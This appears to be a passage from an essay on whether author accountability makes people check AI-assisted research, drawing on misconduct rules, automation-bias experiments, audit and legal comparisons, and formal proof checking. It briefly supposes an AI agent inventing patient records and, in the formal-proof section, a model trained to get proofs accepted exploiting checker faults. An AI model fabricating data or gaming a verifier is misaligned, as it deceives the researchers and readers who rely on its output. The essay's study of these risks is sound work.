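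Frontiers has an interest in leniency, since it publishes many papers and would have to investigate each accusation, but it still seems right about cases like Yates's. The Science Editor position is much stronger when nobody verified the content. In that case, though, the missing checks are the main problem, and an author who disclosed the AI but checked nothing would be just as much at fault. An absolute rule with unreliable detection would also punish some people who had not used AI. Manisha Wardhwa, the research integrity adviser at Springer Nature, recommends a thorough investigation before drawing conclusions, according to *What's changing in AI & research integrity*.

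### When an AI fabrication is the author's misconduct

A retraction doesn't establish that anyone committed misconduct. In the United States, the main federal rule is HHS's *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (2024), from the Department of Health and Human Services. It took effect in January 2025 and covers research with Public Health Service money, including grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Misconduct means fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. To make a finding against a researcher, investigators have to show three things:

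- The conduct departed significantly from what the relevant research community accepts.
- The researcher acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly.
- The evidence makes the charge more likely than not.

A scientist who signs a paper without noticing that an AI agent invented the data has not acted intentionally or knowingly, so a misconduct case depends on whether the scientist was reckless. Bloomberg Law's *HHS Federal Rule Change Clarifies Research Misconduct Proceedings* quotes the new definition of recklessness, which requires "indifference to a known risk of fabrication, falsification, or plagiarism".

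The Office of Research Integrity (ORI, 2026), which oversees research misconduct cases, explained in May how to apply the recklessness standard. The researcher must have proposed, performed, reviewed or reported the research while knowing of a risk of misconduct and being indifferent to it. Departing from accepted practice isn't enough. Failing to be careful isn't enough either, unless the researcher knew of a risk in the particular circumstances.

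Consider again the agent that invented 20 of 4,200 patient records, and three scientists who might have signed its paper:

- The first had seen the agent fill in missing values on an earlier project and submitted the new paper without looking at the data. This is probably reckless.
- The second checked 200 randomly chosen records and happened to miss all 20. That scientist knew about the risk but was not indifferent to it, so a finding of recklessness would be hard to justify.
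- The third checked nothing, because it never occurred to them that the agent might invent a record. They were careless, but may not have been reckless.

The third case shows a weakness in the standard, because the scientist who knows least about the tool has the best defence. That defence should get harder to believe as more people learn that AI models make things up, and a journal form that warns authors about this could help prove that they knew. But knowing that models sometimes invent references may not amount to knowing that this agent might invent patients. ORI's test is therefore less strict than the view of Resnik and colleagues, who consider it reckless to use AI without reviewing the output.

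According to *Long-Awaited Changes to Research Misconduct Rules Have Arrived*, a law firm's alert, the 2018 decision in *ORI v. Kreipke* accepted that an author can be liable for recklessly letting someone else's false material into their work. The decision predates the current definition, so it doesn't settle how much an author must have known about an AI tool.

For grants awarded since 8 December 2025, the National Science Foundation's definition of research misconduct includes misconduct committed "through the use or assistance of other persons, entities, or tools", and explicitly mentions AI, according to Old Dominion University's *NSF has Updated it Research Misconduct guidelines on using AI*. False data generated by a model can therefore still count as misconduct by the researcher.

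ORI released guidance on generative AI in August 2026, and Ankura's *The Research Integrity Challenge Behind ORI’s New AI Guidance* summarises it. Fabrication under the federal rule concerns data or results, so an invented reference may not count, though it could in a literature review, where the references are the data. Disclosing the AI use may help a researcher's defence but doesn't rule out a finding of misconduct, and investigators can't rely on an AI detector alone.

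Scandinavian boards have been stricter about references. In May 2025, the Danish Board on Research Misconduct ruled against Hans Bonde, a former professor at the University of Copenhagen. The University Post reports that the introduction to one of his manuscripts contained ten invented passages and references generated with AI, including a work by a "John Doe". The unanimous ruling was the board's first finding of misconduct in a case involving AI, according to the OECD's *Danish Professor Found Guilty of Scientific Misconduct for Using AI-Generated Fake Sources* (2026). Bonde disputes the ruling, and a critic told the University Post it was disproportionate.

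The Swedish board that dismissed the complaint against Dignum found misconduct in a Lund University doctoral thesis with 14 fabricated references. Lundagård's *AI use suspected in Lund University doctoral thesis* reports that the researcher denied using AI and kept the doctorate. An American scientist with the same reference list might not have committed research misconduct under federal rules, but could have the paper retracted and be banned from arXiv for a year.

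Under the legal definition of misconduct, many AI errors are nobody's offense. Spector-Bagdady, in *The Need for Prospective Integrity Standards for the Use of Generative AI*, warns that AI may increase unintentional fabrication, falsification and plagiarism, and argues for setting standards in advance. That seems better than stretching the definition of recklessness to cover every mistake. If a funder required scientists to compare a sample of an AI agent's records with the source, a scientist who skipped the check would have broken a clear rule, and nobody would need to work out what the scientist knew about the agent.

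Federal findings are also rare. ORI reported two misconduct cases in 2025, three in 2021 and seven in 2016, according to The Scientist's *US Office of Research Integrity Reported Just Two Misconduct Cases in 2025*. Universities can discipline people without a federal finding, and some ORI cases end in other ways, so the numbers understate how often researchers face consequences. Still, authors have more reason to worry about being caught by a journal or an employer than by ORI.

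### Who finds the errors

Outsiders raised concerns about the rat figures, the autism figure and the survey of AI users after publication. A referee had questioned the rat figures before publication, but the journal didn't act. Named authors mattered mostly afterward, when editors needed someone to question, and even then the education editors could not explain their own references.

Authors sometimes find their own errors. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand found inconsistencies in the data behind their prize-winning 2024 paper in *Science*, which reported that talking to an AI chatbot weakens people's belief in conspiracy theories. The journal issued an expression of concern. The authors say a reanalysis supports the original findings. Accountability worked much as the ICMJE intends in this case, but only after other researchers had cited the paper almost 200 times.

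We can't tell from retractions how often authors catch AI errors before publication. If a scientist notices 20 invented patients in a draft and deletes them, there is nothing to retract.

To find out what happens to errors that get through, it is better to start with a list of faulty papers, such as the Lancet audit of fabricated references, than with a list of retractions. Journals had retracted or corrected only 1.6% of the papers the audit flagged, about 45 out of 2,810, according to R&D World. None of those retractions or corrections addressed the fabricated references. The flagged papers included 28 clinical trials and 79 systematic reviews, which can influence how doctors treat patients. Some of the flagged papers had been out for only a few weeks, so journals will probably act on more of them. Alex Glynn (2024), who collects papers with leftover chatbot phrases and similar signs of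 undeclared AI use, also found that journals had corrected very few.

Those cases are easy to detect because anyone can spot a chatbot phrase or look up a reference. If the agent's 20 invented patients had plausible ages, diagnoses and prescriptions, a reader would have no reason to complain, and the paper would probably never appear in a count of AI-related retractions. As AI tools make fewer obvious mistakes, that count could fall even if the number of false findings rises.

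## Whether accountability makes people check more carefully

An author who checks only out of fear of exposure has much more reason to look up the references than to check for invented patients. How much this matters depends on whether fear of exposure makes people check at all. Some evidence on this comes from pilots, auditors, referees and lawyers, who also have to answer for work they may not have checked properly.

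### When a check is worth the author's time

In the simple rule for deterrence, *q* was the chance that a check would catch an error. It helps to split this in two, so that *q* is only the chance that part of a paper contains a serious error, and *r* is the share of such errors that the check would find. The chance of exposure is still *d*, and *L* is still the author's loss, here in hours of work. If the check takes *c* hours, fear alone justifies it only if

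*q* × *r* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Here are two cases with invented numbers:

| | Error deep in the analysis | Fabricated references |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an error (*q*) | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Share the check finds (*r*) | 0.8 | 1 |
| Chance of exposure (*d*) | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Loss if exposed (*L*) | 500 hours | 500 hours |
| **Expected loss avoided** | **4 hours** | **50 hours** |
| Cost of the check (*c*) | 20 hours | 2 hours |
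| Does the author check? | No | Yes |

The author checks the references and leaves the analysis alone, although an error in the analysis would usually do readers more harm.

Doubling the loss to 1,000 hours would not change either decision. The journal could make the analysis worth checking by raising the chance of exposure from 5% to just over 25%, or by helping the author check it in under 4 hours. If it only raises the penalty, it mostly creates a moral crumple zone, in which a person takes the blame for an automated system's errors.

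Penalties can also draw effort away from deep errors. Suppose an author plans to spend the last 20 hours before a deadline checking the code. If the author hears about arXiv's ban and spends two of those hours on the references, the code check will be incomplete. In *When Thinking Pays Off*, Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025) mention the same problem in research on pay, where employees rewarded for one part of a job may neglect the rest.

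The model uses true probabilities, but real authors have to guess them. Someone who believes that an AI agent never invents data will set *q* near zero, and no penalty will persuade them to check.

### Why co-authors may not help

Suppose public data and code raise the chance of exposing the deep error to 40%. The check now avoids an expected loss of 32 hours, so a sole author would spend the 20 hours on it. Suppose instead that the author has a coauthor with the same skills and as much to lose. If each thinks there is a 50% chance that the other has already checked the analysis, the benefit falls to 16 hours, below the 20 hours the check takes, and neither checks.

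Game theorists call this a volunteer's dilemma. If the authors don't talk to each other and all behave alike, each will check just often enough that the others are indifferent between checking and not checking. That happens when the chance that none of an author's co-authors checks is 20/32, or 62.5%. The chance that nobody checks is then 39% with two authors and 56% with five, so adding authors makes it less likely that anybody checks. Holding all co-authors jointly responsible, as arXiv typically does, would not solve this, because the calculation already assumes that every author would suffer the full penalty.

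Real co-authors can ask each other who has checked what, which is a good reason to agree on the checks at the start and put a name next to each one. A standard contribution statement would not do this, because it records who did the analysis, not who checked it.

### Automation bias in simulated flights

Some of the best evidence on how people check machines comes from aviation, where psychologists have studied automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. This bias leads to errors of omission, where people miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it, and errors of commission, where they follow its wrong instructions even though better information is available.

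*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew simulated flights on a computer. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events such as a gauge entering its red zone. The aid failed to announce 6 of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six, and students without it missed 0.18. The aid also gave six wrong instructions. Students followed an average of 3.92 of them, although they knew that the gauges were always accurate and the aid was not.

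Across all 100 events, the students with the aid still got more right, about 89 compared with 84 for those without it. A scientist using an AI agent might likewise make fewer errors overall but miss some they would have caught alone.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and automation bias*, tested whether accountability reduces automation bias. About 180 students did a similar simulated flight. Some were not accountable for their performance, while others expected to have to justify their overall performance, the accuracy of their decisions, or a narrower part of the task such as their response time. Students who were accountable for overall performance or accuracy showed less automation bias, but accountability for the narrower parts did not have this benefit.

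This is probably the most direct experimental support for the idea behind the authorship rule. It also suggests that people check what they expect to be asked about. A scientist may be accountable to a journal for accuracy and to a university for the number of papers, and the university probably asks more often.

The result with students did not carry over to professionals. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put airline pilots through simulated flights and found that imposing accountability had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check the automation more and make fewer errors, but this is only a correlation. Conscientious pilots may feel more accountable and also check more. Experienced scientists seem closer to these pilots than to the students. They already know their names are on their work, so reminding them may not add much.

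In another experiment, Skitka compared 48 students flying alone with 48 pairs. The second person in each pair helped monitor the flight but also had multiplication problems to solve, much as a co-author has other work to do. Pairs made no fewer errors than individuals. Skitka cites an earlier experiment in which people trying to spot brief flashes on a screen made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone.

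The same experiment compared three kinds of training. Out of six chances to follow a wrong instruction, students made the following number of errors:

| What students learned before the flight | Average errors of commission |
|---|---|
| They could verify the aid's instructions | 3.84 |
| They must verify the aid's instructions | 3.31 |
| They must verify them, and people tend to rely on such aids too much, in these specific ways | 2.59 |

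Only the students who learned about the typical errors did significantly better than the others. Telling students they must verify had no reliable effect, and neither did showing the word "Verify" beside each instruction. None of these measures reduced errors of omission.

The ICMJE's instruction to review AI output carefully is much like telling students that they must verify the aid's output. A journal might do better to show authors errors that AI agents have made, such as filling in missing patient records. But the students could check the aid by glancing at a gauge, while a scientist may need 20 hours to check the code. Training that gets someone to look at a gauge may not be enough to get a scientist to spend that long checking code.

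### Which kinds of accountability help

Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed psychological experiments in which people expected to have to justify their judgements. They concluded that accountability makes people think harder and more self-critically only under fairly specific conditions. The table compares these conditions with the position of a scientific author:

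| Condition | Does it hold for authors? |
|---|---|
| People know before they form an opinion that they will have to justify it | Partly. They know the rule in advance, but most hard questions come after they have committed to a conclusion |
| They don't know which answer the audience wants | Often not. Authors know that journals like clear, new results |
| The audience cares about accuracy | Usually |
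| The audience asks how they reached the judgement and not only whether it was right | Sometimes. Referees ask about methods but seldom about how the authors checked AI output |
| The audience is well informed and has a legitimate reason to ask | Usually for referees, less often for the public |

When the conditions aren't met, accountability can backfire. People who know what their audience thinks tend to move towards that view. People who take a position before learning that they must justify it tend to look for arguments that defend it. An author who receives a complaint about a published paper is in the second situation, which may partly explain why editors often get unhelpful replies. Accountability also can't give people skills or information they lack.

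Outside the laboratory, the audience can matter even more. *Do the Right Thing* put staff from several advertising agencies through a simulated meeting about an advertisement. It found that accountability could lead them to emphasise what was acceptable to the people they answered to rather than the most accurate information. A junior scientist who answers to the head of a laboratory may do the same if the head wants the paper published.

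Psychologists distinguish between process accountability, where people have to justify how they reached a judgement, and outcome accountability, where others judge them by the result. Lerner and Tetlock favoured process accountability, and *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, a later review chapter, also describes experiments that emphasise its benefits. But the chapter warns of gaps in these experiments, especially how little attention they pay to what employees infer from the form of accountability about how their evaluators see them. For example, a researcher might take a demand to log every check as a sign of distrust.

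Retractions and bans are mostly outcome accountability, because journals usually ask how authors worked only after someone finds a fault. An editor who asks an author to reconstruct two randomly chosen results before publication is using process accountability. The experiments give some reason to expect the editor's request to work better than retractions and bans, if the author knows about it early enough to do the checks.

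### Experiments with AI output

The most relevant recent work is *When humans stop thinking* (Le and Kunz, 2026), which reports six experiments with 1,370 people. In one, participants imagined working for a marketing agency that used AI to write four social media posts for a clothing shop. The posts had to mention the shop's opening hours, its collection service and free shipping on orders over $50. The researchers told some participants that they were responsible for thoroughly verifying the posts and would have to submit them to a manager. Those with little accountability for checking were more likely to approve output that contained errors.

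The effect was worse when the task was complex and people had a lot to do. When the work depended on several people, those who had become complacent were less willing to check the AI's output. Both results fit the worry about co-authors, who are often busy and can assume that somebody else has checked.

Le and Kunz disagree in one respect with the older research on process accountability. In their experiment on a warranty claim, complacent people were less likely to accept wrong AI output when accountable for the outcome than when accountable for the process. Le and Kunz suggest that people who must follow a procedure can mistake following it for real checking.

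The two findings may be compatible, because "process" can mean different things. People need to understand their reasoning to defend it to an expert, but they can complete a list of required steps without that understanding. Ticking "I have reviewed the AI output" on a submission form is more like completing a list of steps than defending one's reasoning.

These experiments show fairly well that people check less when they don't expect to be held accountable for it. They are weaker evidence that authorship rules improve science. The participants were playing a role, comparing a post with a few facts takes a minute, and some of the experiments measured willingness to check rather than actual checking. Scientific authors are already somewhat accountable, so the experiments may be better evidence of what would happen if journals dropped the rule than of what they would gain by making it stricter.

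Raising the stakes can even make people rely on AI more. Johnson (2025), in *Raising the Stakes*, asked 52 people to diagnose an invented disease from pictures of block-shaped creatures, with advice from an AI system that was right on 28 of the 40 pictures. One group was told that the disease was mild and that a £1.50 bonus depended on getting at least 75% right. The other was told that it was life-threatening and that a £4.50 bonus depended on getting at least 90% right. (Everyone received £4.50 in the end.)

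People in the high-stakes group took longer over each diagnosis but were no more accurate, and they followed the AI's wrong advice more often. Without AI advice, the stakes made no significant difference to accuracy. Johnson suggests that people unsure of their own judgement may have deferred to the AI under pressure, perhaps partly to share the responsibility.

The experiment was small, and it tested penalties more than accountability because nobody had to explain their decisions. Still, it reflects a common problem in science. Participants could check the AI only against their own eyesight, just as a clinician may have no good way to check an agent's statistics. In the model, *r* is low for both, and raising *L* gives them more to worry about but no better way to check.

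Holstein and colleagues derive a similar result. In their model, a person can accept an AI's answer or work the problem out alone, which costs effort. If *P* is the person's chance of being right when working alone, *c* is the cost of doing so, and *S* is how much better off they are with a right answer than a wrong one, they should accept the AI's answer whenever its chance of being right is at least

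*P* − *c* / *S*

Even a rational person will therefore accept advice from an AI that is less accurate than they are, as long as the difference is small enough. The model assumes that people always find out whether the answer was right, but in science they often don't. Suppose a scientist working alone would be right 95% of the time, needs 2 hours to work out an answer, and loses 100 hours if somebody exposes an error. If exposure is certain, the scientist accepts the AI's answer when the AI is at least 93% reliable. If the chance of exposure is 5%, the expected loss from an error falls to 5 hours, and the AI needs to be only 55% reliable.

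Holstein and colleagues then tested whether paying people to think for themselves would help. They asked 180 people to classify 30 distorted images with an AI system's advice. Everyone could earn at most £1.80, but the payment rules differed:

| Group | Pay for a right answer | Bonus for getting it right alone |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 6p | None |
| Fixed bonus | 3p | 3p on every image |
| Targeted bonus | 3p | 6p, only where the AI was not confident |

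The targeted bonus reduced overreliance and improved results. The fixed bonus led some people to pursue the reward at the expense of accuracy. This suggests that a journal should concentrate on the parts of a paper where the AI is most likely to be wrong, instead of demanding equal proof of checking for every line. Doing so would be harder for a journal than it was in the experiment, where the AI displayed a calibrated confidence level for each image and the organisers knew the right answers.

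It's unclear how far these laboratory results apply to experts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct wrong AI suggestions when doing so took extra effort, and says that the size of automation bias seems to depend partly on accountability. But *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. All four studies without such evidence gave experts tasks that fitted their work, while five of the other nine used online workers who had no stake in the task and earned more by finishing quickly.

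According to the survey, this suggests that a lack of incentive to check explains much of the bias in earlier studies. That is reassuring about experts who care about the answer, but less so about a scientist whose university rewards the number of papers, because that scientist also gains by finishing quickly.

### Auditors who sign their own names

Auditors are in some ways closer to authors. The partner who leads an audit vouches for accounts that other people prepared, relying on checks done mostly by junior staff. Some countries that once let partners sign with just their firm's name later required them to sign their own, so researchers can compare audits from before and after a named person became publicly responsible for them.

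Carcello and Li (2013), in *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature*, studied the first year in which the United Kingdom required the partner in charge of an audit to sign the report. Companies reported smaller abnormal accruals, which are accounting adjustments that a company's normal business doesn't explain and that managers can use to inflate profits. Fewer companies only just reached an earnings target, auditors expressed reservations about accounts more often, and audit fees rose. Comparisons with matched companies in the United States and elsewhere in Europe generally supported the view that the signature requirement had improved audits.

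Since 31 January 2017, audit firms in the United States have had to name the lead partner on a separate form, which they can file up to 35 days after the audit report. Burke, Hoitash and Hoitash (2019), in *Audit partner identification and characteristics*, compared audits before and after the change and found that audit quality and fees rose and that firms finished sooner.

Cunningham, Li and colleagues (2019), in *What's in a Name?*, saw a similar rise in several measures but doubted that the rule had caused it. They compared the affected companies with two control groups, one whose auditors' names were already known from shareholder meetings and another whose audit reports came out just before the rule took effect. Relative to these groups, eight of nine measures of quality showed no significant change. The exception was that companies recognised bad news in their earnings sooner. Fees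 rose by about 4% relative to one control group, but not significantly relative to the other.

The results don't rule out a small benefit, since the data for the eight quality measures were compatible with an effect of up to a third of a standard deviation. They also show how misleading a simple before-and-after comparison can be. If a publisher announces that papers improved after it tightened its rules, that alone doesn't show that the rules caused the improvement.

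Britain may have seen a larger effect for several reasons. American partners don't sign the report personally, which Cunningham and colleagues note removes any psychological effect of signing. American auditors also already faced more lawsuits and stricter oversight. But signing doesn't always help. *Impact of the disclosure of audit engagement partners on audit quality* contrasts the British improvement with the lack of an effect in the Netherlands, where Blay, Notbohm and colleagues (2014) studied a signature rule in *Audit Quality Effects of an Individual Audit Engagement Partner Signature Mandate*.

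Investors don't seem to have learned much from the American forms. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Investors Care Who Led the Audit?* (2024), early research found no significant market reaction when firms filed them. Opponents of the rule had argued that partners already answered to their firms and to regulators, so naming them publicly would add little.

This evidence applies most directly to AI companies that publish papers without naming any individual. If OpenAI named the employees who checked each proof, the change would resemble the American rule and might not improve the checking unless those employees also faced new questions or consequences. The evidence is less useful for ordinary papers, which have always named their authors. Auditors also have a legal duty to check, training in how to do it, and inspectors who examine their work. Few scientists have all three. A signature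 could therefore matter more in science, because scientists have fewer other reasons to check, or it could matter less, because nobody follows it up.

### Referees who sign their reviews

Signed peer review is the only one of these examples from scientific publishing. Referees usually review anonymously, but several journals have run randomised trials in which some referees signed their reports. A referee who signs is accountable for how well they examined the finding, though not for the finding itself.

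Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998), in *Effect on the quality of peer review of blinding reviewers and asking them to sign their reports*, measured how many errors referees found. They took a paper that the BMJ had accepted, inserted eight weaknesses, and sent it to 420 referees. The 221 who responded commented on an average of two of the eight, and asking referees to sign their reports made no significant difference to that number.

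Two other trials measured the quality of reviews, as judged by editors or authors, and got different results. *Effect of open peer review on quality of reviews and on reviewers' recommendations* (van Rooyen, Godlee and colleagues, 1999) found that telling authors the referee's name did not improve reviews for the BMJ. It also made referees more likely to decline to review (35%, compared with 23% of those who could remain anonymous). *Open peer review* (Walsh, Rooney and colleagues, 2000) found that signed reviews at the British Journal of Psychiatry were somewhat better and more polite, and took longer. Referees who signed were also more likely to recommend publication, perhaps because they didn't want to offend the authors.

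That last effect resembles Lerner and Tetlock's finding that people move towards an audience's views when they know what those views are. Authors face less of this pressure, because finding a mistake in their own paper offends nobody, except perhaps a co-author.

The trial with planted errors comes closest to testing whether people catch more scientific errors when their names are attached to the work, and it found no benefit. But it is only limited evidence about authors. Referees are unpaid volunteers who usually don't have the data, and missing an error in a signed review is unlikely to ruin anyone's career. Authors have more to lose and better access to the data. The trial does suggest that attaching a name can't make up for a lack of time and information.

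### Lawyers who file invented cases

Lawyers are a strong test of whether accountability makes people check more carefully, because they have almost every reason to check their references. A lawyer who signs an American federal court filing certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into its legal claims. Looking up a cited case takes a few minutes. The opposing side has a strong motive to find a fabricated one, and the judge can fine the lawyer or refer them for professional discipline. In 2023, a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in *Mata v. Avianca* after they relied on cases that ChatGPT had invented, and newspapers around the world covered the story.

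Yet the number of known cases keeps growing. The lawyer Damien Charlotin maintains a database of court decisions about AI-invented material, mostly fake citations. eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025) reported that the database grew from 149 cases in June 2025 to 690 in mid-December. According to the legal AI company Vaquill, it listed 2,184 cases by 10 October 2026, including 1,492 from the United States. The database grew by an average of about three cases a day in the second half of 2025 and about five a day since then.

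Riana Pfefferkorn, who analysed the database for Stanford, found that people representing themselves accounted for most of the American cases (quoted in Willison, 2025). They have no law licence to lose and may not know how to look up a case. Counting every case in the database therefore greatly overstates how often professional accountability has failed.

The database also can't show how often accountability works. Courts receive millions of filings, and the database doesn't count those where a lawyer noticed an invented case and removed it. The number it does count could rise simply because more people use AI or because judges have become better at spotting fabrications. Sanctions could therefore prevent most fabricated citations even as the total grows.

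The cases do show that a signature, an easy check and a real risk of punishment aren't enough to make everyone check. One likely reason is that some lawyers underestimated *q*. They didn't think a model would invent a case, or assumed that a specialised legal tool wouldn't. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites research by Magesh and colleagues, who found that leading AI legal research tools gave false or misleading answers between 17% and 33% of the time, even though these tools look up real documents before answering.

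Fabrications may also come from tools that people don't think of as sources. Social Science Space, which analysed cases up to December 2025, found Grammarly among the tools involved and warned that even automated proofreading carries some risk. A lawyer who checked every citation before the final proofread could still file a wrong one.

Courts have responded partly with more instructions. One American state now requires filings to include verification that the legal authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited", UNC Law Library reports. This may help people who didn't know they had to check. But lawyers already had that duty, and in Skitka's experiment, learning about typical errors helped while a bare instruction to verify did not. Lawyers may now be learning more about such errors from publicity about sanctions than from the rules.

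Law is a close comparison for scientific references. Scientists have weaker reasons to check them than lawyers do, because no opponent gets paid to look for mistakes and most journals impose milder penalties. arXiv's ban is unlikely to eliminate fabricated references, since court sanctions have not. The comparison is much less informative about deep errors, such as invented patients. After fabricated citations, the most common problems that Social Science Space found included misrepresented precedents and false quotations, which an opponent can still find by reading the original.

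### The missing test of authorship rules

No published study seems to have directly tested whether authorship rules make scientific findings more accurate. He and Bu compared journals with and without AI policies, but they measured AI-generated text, not errors. Le and Kunz mention journals' authorship rules as an example of how accountability can make people more careful, but their experiments were about service work.

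Researchers could study whether accountability rules make authors check more carefully by looking at two rule changes. The ICMJE added its accountability condition in 2013, and after the Surgisphere papers, The Lancet began requiring more than one author to verify the data. Researchers could compare papers from before and after each change with papers from journals that didn't change their rules. Retractions would be a poor measure of success, because a rule that made authors more accountable might reduce retractions by preventing errors or increase them by leading authors to admit more errors.

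A randomised trial would be more convincing. A journal could tell half its authors, when they submit, that an editor may ask them to reconstruct a result. Independent analysts who didn't know which group a paper belonged to could then rerun both groups' analyses and count the serious errors.

The trial would have to be large. If 20% of papers normally contained a serious error and the rule reduced that to 15%, the journal would need about 900 papers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 20 hours per paper, rerunning 1,800 analyses would take 36,000 hours, or more than 22 years of one person's work.

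## Checks that do not depend on a named author

The analysts in that trial could find serious errors in a paper without knowing who wrote it. Some existing checks don't require knowing the author either. A computer can verify a mathematical proof, an AI model can search for counterexamples, a panel of experts can assess what a result means, and another laboratory can repeat an experiment. People still have to decide which check to use and what to do about the answer.

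### Formal proof

Proof assistants such as Lean use a specialised programming language for definitions, theorem statements and proofs. A small program called the kernel checks that every step of a proof follows from the definitions, the assumptions and the earlier steps. The check is the same whether a person or an AI model wrote the proof.

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* explains why formalising a proof is hard for people. A proof written for human readers skips obvious steps and builds on centuries of published work, while a Lean proof must include every step and start from the small part of mathematics that people have already formalised. Formalising Fermat's Last Theorem was expected to take years. AI models can now write formal proofs in bulk, so people mainly have to compare the formal statement with the paper.

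An author can leave a gap in a Lean proof by writing "sorry", and a theorem can look finished while relying on another theorem that has such a gap. These gaps are easy to catch because Lean can list every unproved assumption behind a theorem. If the list contains only the standard axioms, the formal statement is proved, though it may still differ from the statement in the paper.

Mickus and Petkevičius (2026), in *ProofVMM*, give a small example. A well-known theorem holds that for any two numbers *a* and *b* that are zero or greater,

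√(*ab*) ≤ (*a* + *b*) / 2

With 4 and 9, for instance, the left side is 6 and the right side is 6.5. If an AI agent formalises the theorem only for numbers that are 1 or greater, Lean will accept a correct proof of that version. But the proof doesn't cover 0.2 and 0.5, so it doesn't establish the theorem in the paper.

The full theorem also happens to be true in this example, but that isn't always so. It is easy to prove that *x*² ≥ *x* for every number from 1 up, but a paper that claimed this for all positive numbers would be wrong, since 0.5² is 0.25.

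Other mismatches come from Lean's own conventions. When Mickus worked with an AI agent on fast multiplication, the agent wrote an expression for the seventh root of 12, which is about 1.43. Lean treated the 1/7 in the exponent as whole-number division, which gives 0, so the expression equalled 1. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes a project in which Lean assigned the value 0 to infinite sums that had no finite value, which hid a missing condition. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) lists further traps, such as natural-number subtraction, where 3 − 5 is 0.

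The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* warns about these translation errors. It adds that unreliable formalisations, like unreliable written arguments, can be hard to tell from correct proofs.

### Who checks the translation

AI models can help compare a formal statement with the original. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (Venturim, Silva and colleagues, 2026) tested two models on 98 definitions and theorems from three projects. In one project, the original theorem needed a single constant to work in every case, but the Lean version let the constant vary by case, which is a weaker claim.

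When Gemini 3.8 Flash labelled a result fully formalised, it was wrong 17.9% of the time. GPT-6 Sol never made that mistake, but it identified only 52.4% of the fully formalised results. Only seven results were fully formalised, so the percentages are rough. Venturim and colleagues recommend that a person confirm a match before anyone relies on it.

Mickus and Petkevičius cite a proof by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen that no algorithm can decide in every case whether a formalisation preserves the original meaning, so this check cannot be fully automated. The same team found that a formalised Navier–Stokes proof had altered the original paper's assumptions about derivatives.

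The comparison can still be much quicker than reading the proof. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, developed with Claude, that is about 17.4 million lines of Lean long. Reviewers did not need to read every line. They confirmed that the formal statement matched the version of the hypothesis already in Mathlib, Lean's main library, and ran independent checkers on the whole proof.

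That worked because Mathlib already had a trusted statement of the famous problem. A new theorem in an ordinary paper often has no such statement. Mickus and Petkevičius audited ten projects on the multiplication problem. Five were labelled "Proved", but two of those had proved only special cases. Epoch AI, a research organisation, used AI to formalise 18 of the 68 problems in one of its benchmarks and acknowledges that the statements may still contain errors.

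The checker can also have faults. DeMillo and Lipton (2026) report in *The Industrialization of Noise* that Lean accepted invalid AI-generated proofs in 2026, including a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about whole numbers. A separate checker, Nanoda, missed the errors too because it shared some of Lean's faults. This is a good reason to use several checkers written by different people. An AI model trained to get proofs accepted might find such a fault, even if a mathematician making honest mistakes almost never would.

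### Searching for counterexamples

Most mathematics papers have no formal proof, but an AI model can still look for errors in them. *AI reviews are the new normal* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) describes a study by Tim Gehrunger, a mathematician at ETH Zurich, and his colleagues. They asked GPT-6.1 Sol to extract the main theorems from arXiv papers and search for explicit counterexamples.

A counterexample is useful because people can often check it without trusting the model that found it. For example, the number 9 refutes the claim that every odd number above 1 is prime. In research mathematics, a counterexample may be a complicated object, but checking it is still usually easier than finding it.

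The study sorted papers by the most serious problem found:

| Result | January 2025 to July 2026 (656 papers) | August and September 2026 (137 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| No counterexample | 35.67% | 60.58% |
| Edge case: the intent is clear but the literal statement has a gap | 27.9% | 21.9% |
| Minor error with a simple repair | 30.49% | 16.06% |
| Major error: a central claim needs reworking | 5.95% | 1.46% |

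Gehrunger writes that each counterexample was "verified and classified by severity", but he doesn't explain in his post who did this or how. The omission matters most for separating minor errors from major ones, which depends partly on judgement. Two mathematicians can agree that a theorem fails for one object and still disagree about how much of the paper has to change.

The percentages for major errors correspond to 39 papers in the earlier group and two in the later one. If the underlying rate had stayed the same, the chance of two or fewer in the later group would be about 2%. The share of papers with no counterexample also rose sharply, so the improvement probably isn't just luck.

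This doesn't show that authors were checking more. Gehrunger thinks some of them had already run an AI check and fixed what it found, which fits what colleagues tell him. But he also suggests that models may be worse at spotting errors in AI-generated arguments, in which case some of the errors would still be there. More than a quarter of arXiv papers in the later period acknowledged AI use. AI help could also have led authors to make fewer mistakes, or the two groups could have come from different areas of mathematics.

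Researchers could test some of these explanations by asking the 137 papers' authors whether they ran an AI check before posting. They could also plant the same kinds of error in human-written and AI-written papers and see whether the model catches the errors equally often in both.

If authors did check more, it might be because an AI review takes little effort rather than because they fear exposure. An author who only wants to be right has reason to run one. In the earlier model of deterrence, AI review lowers the cost *c* but doesn't change the penalty *L*.

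The search also misses some errors. If a theorem is true but its published proof is wrong, there is no counterexample to find. So when the model finds none, the proof may still be wrong, or the model may have missed a counterexample. Other AI reviewers look for a wider range of mistakes. For example, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, built a checker based on GPT-5 to count errors in published papers about AI. Such checkers can find more errors, but confirming a flawed experiment may take a person more work than confirming a counterexample.

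### A panel of cryptographers

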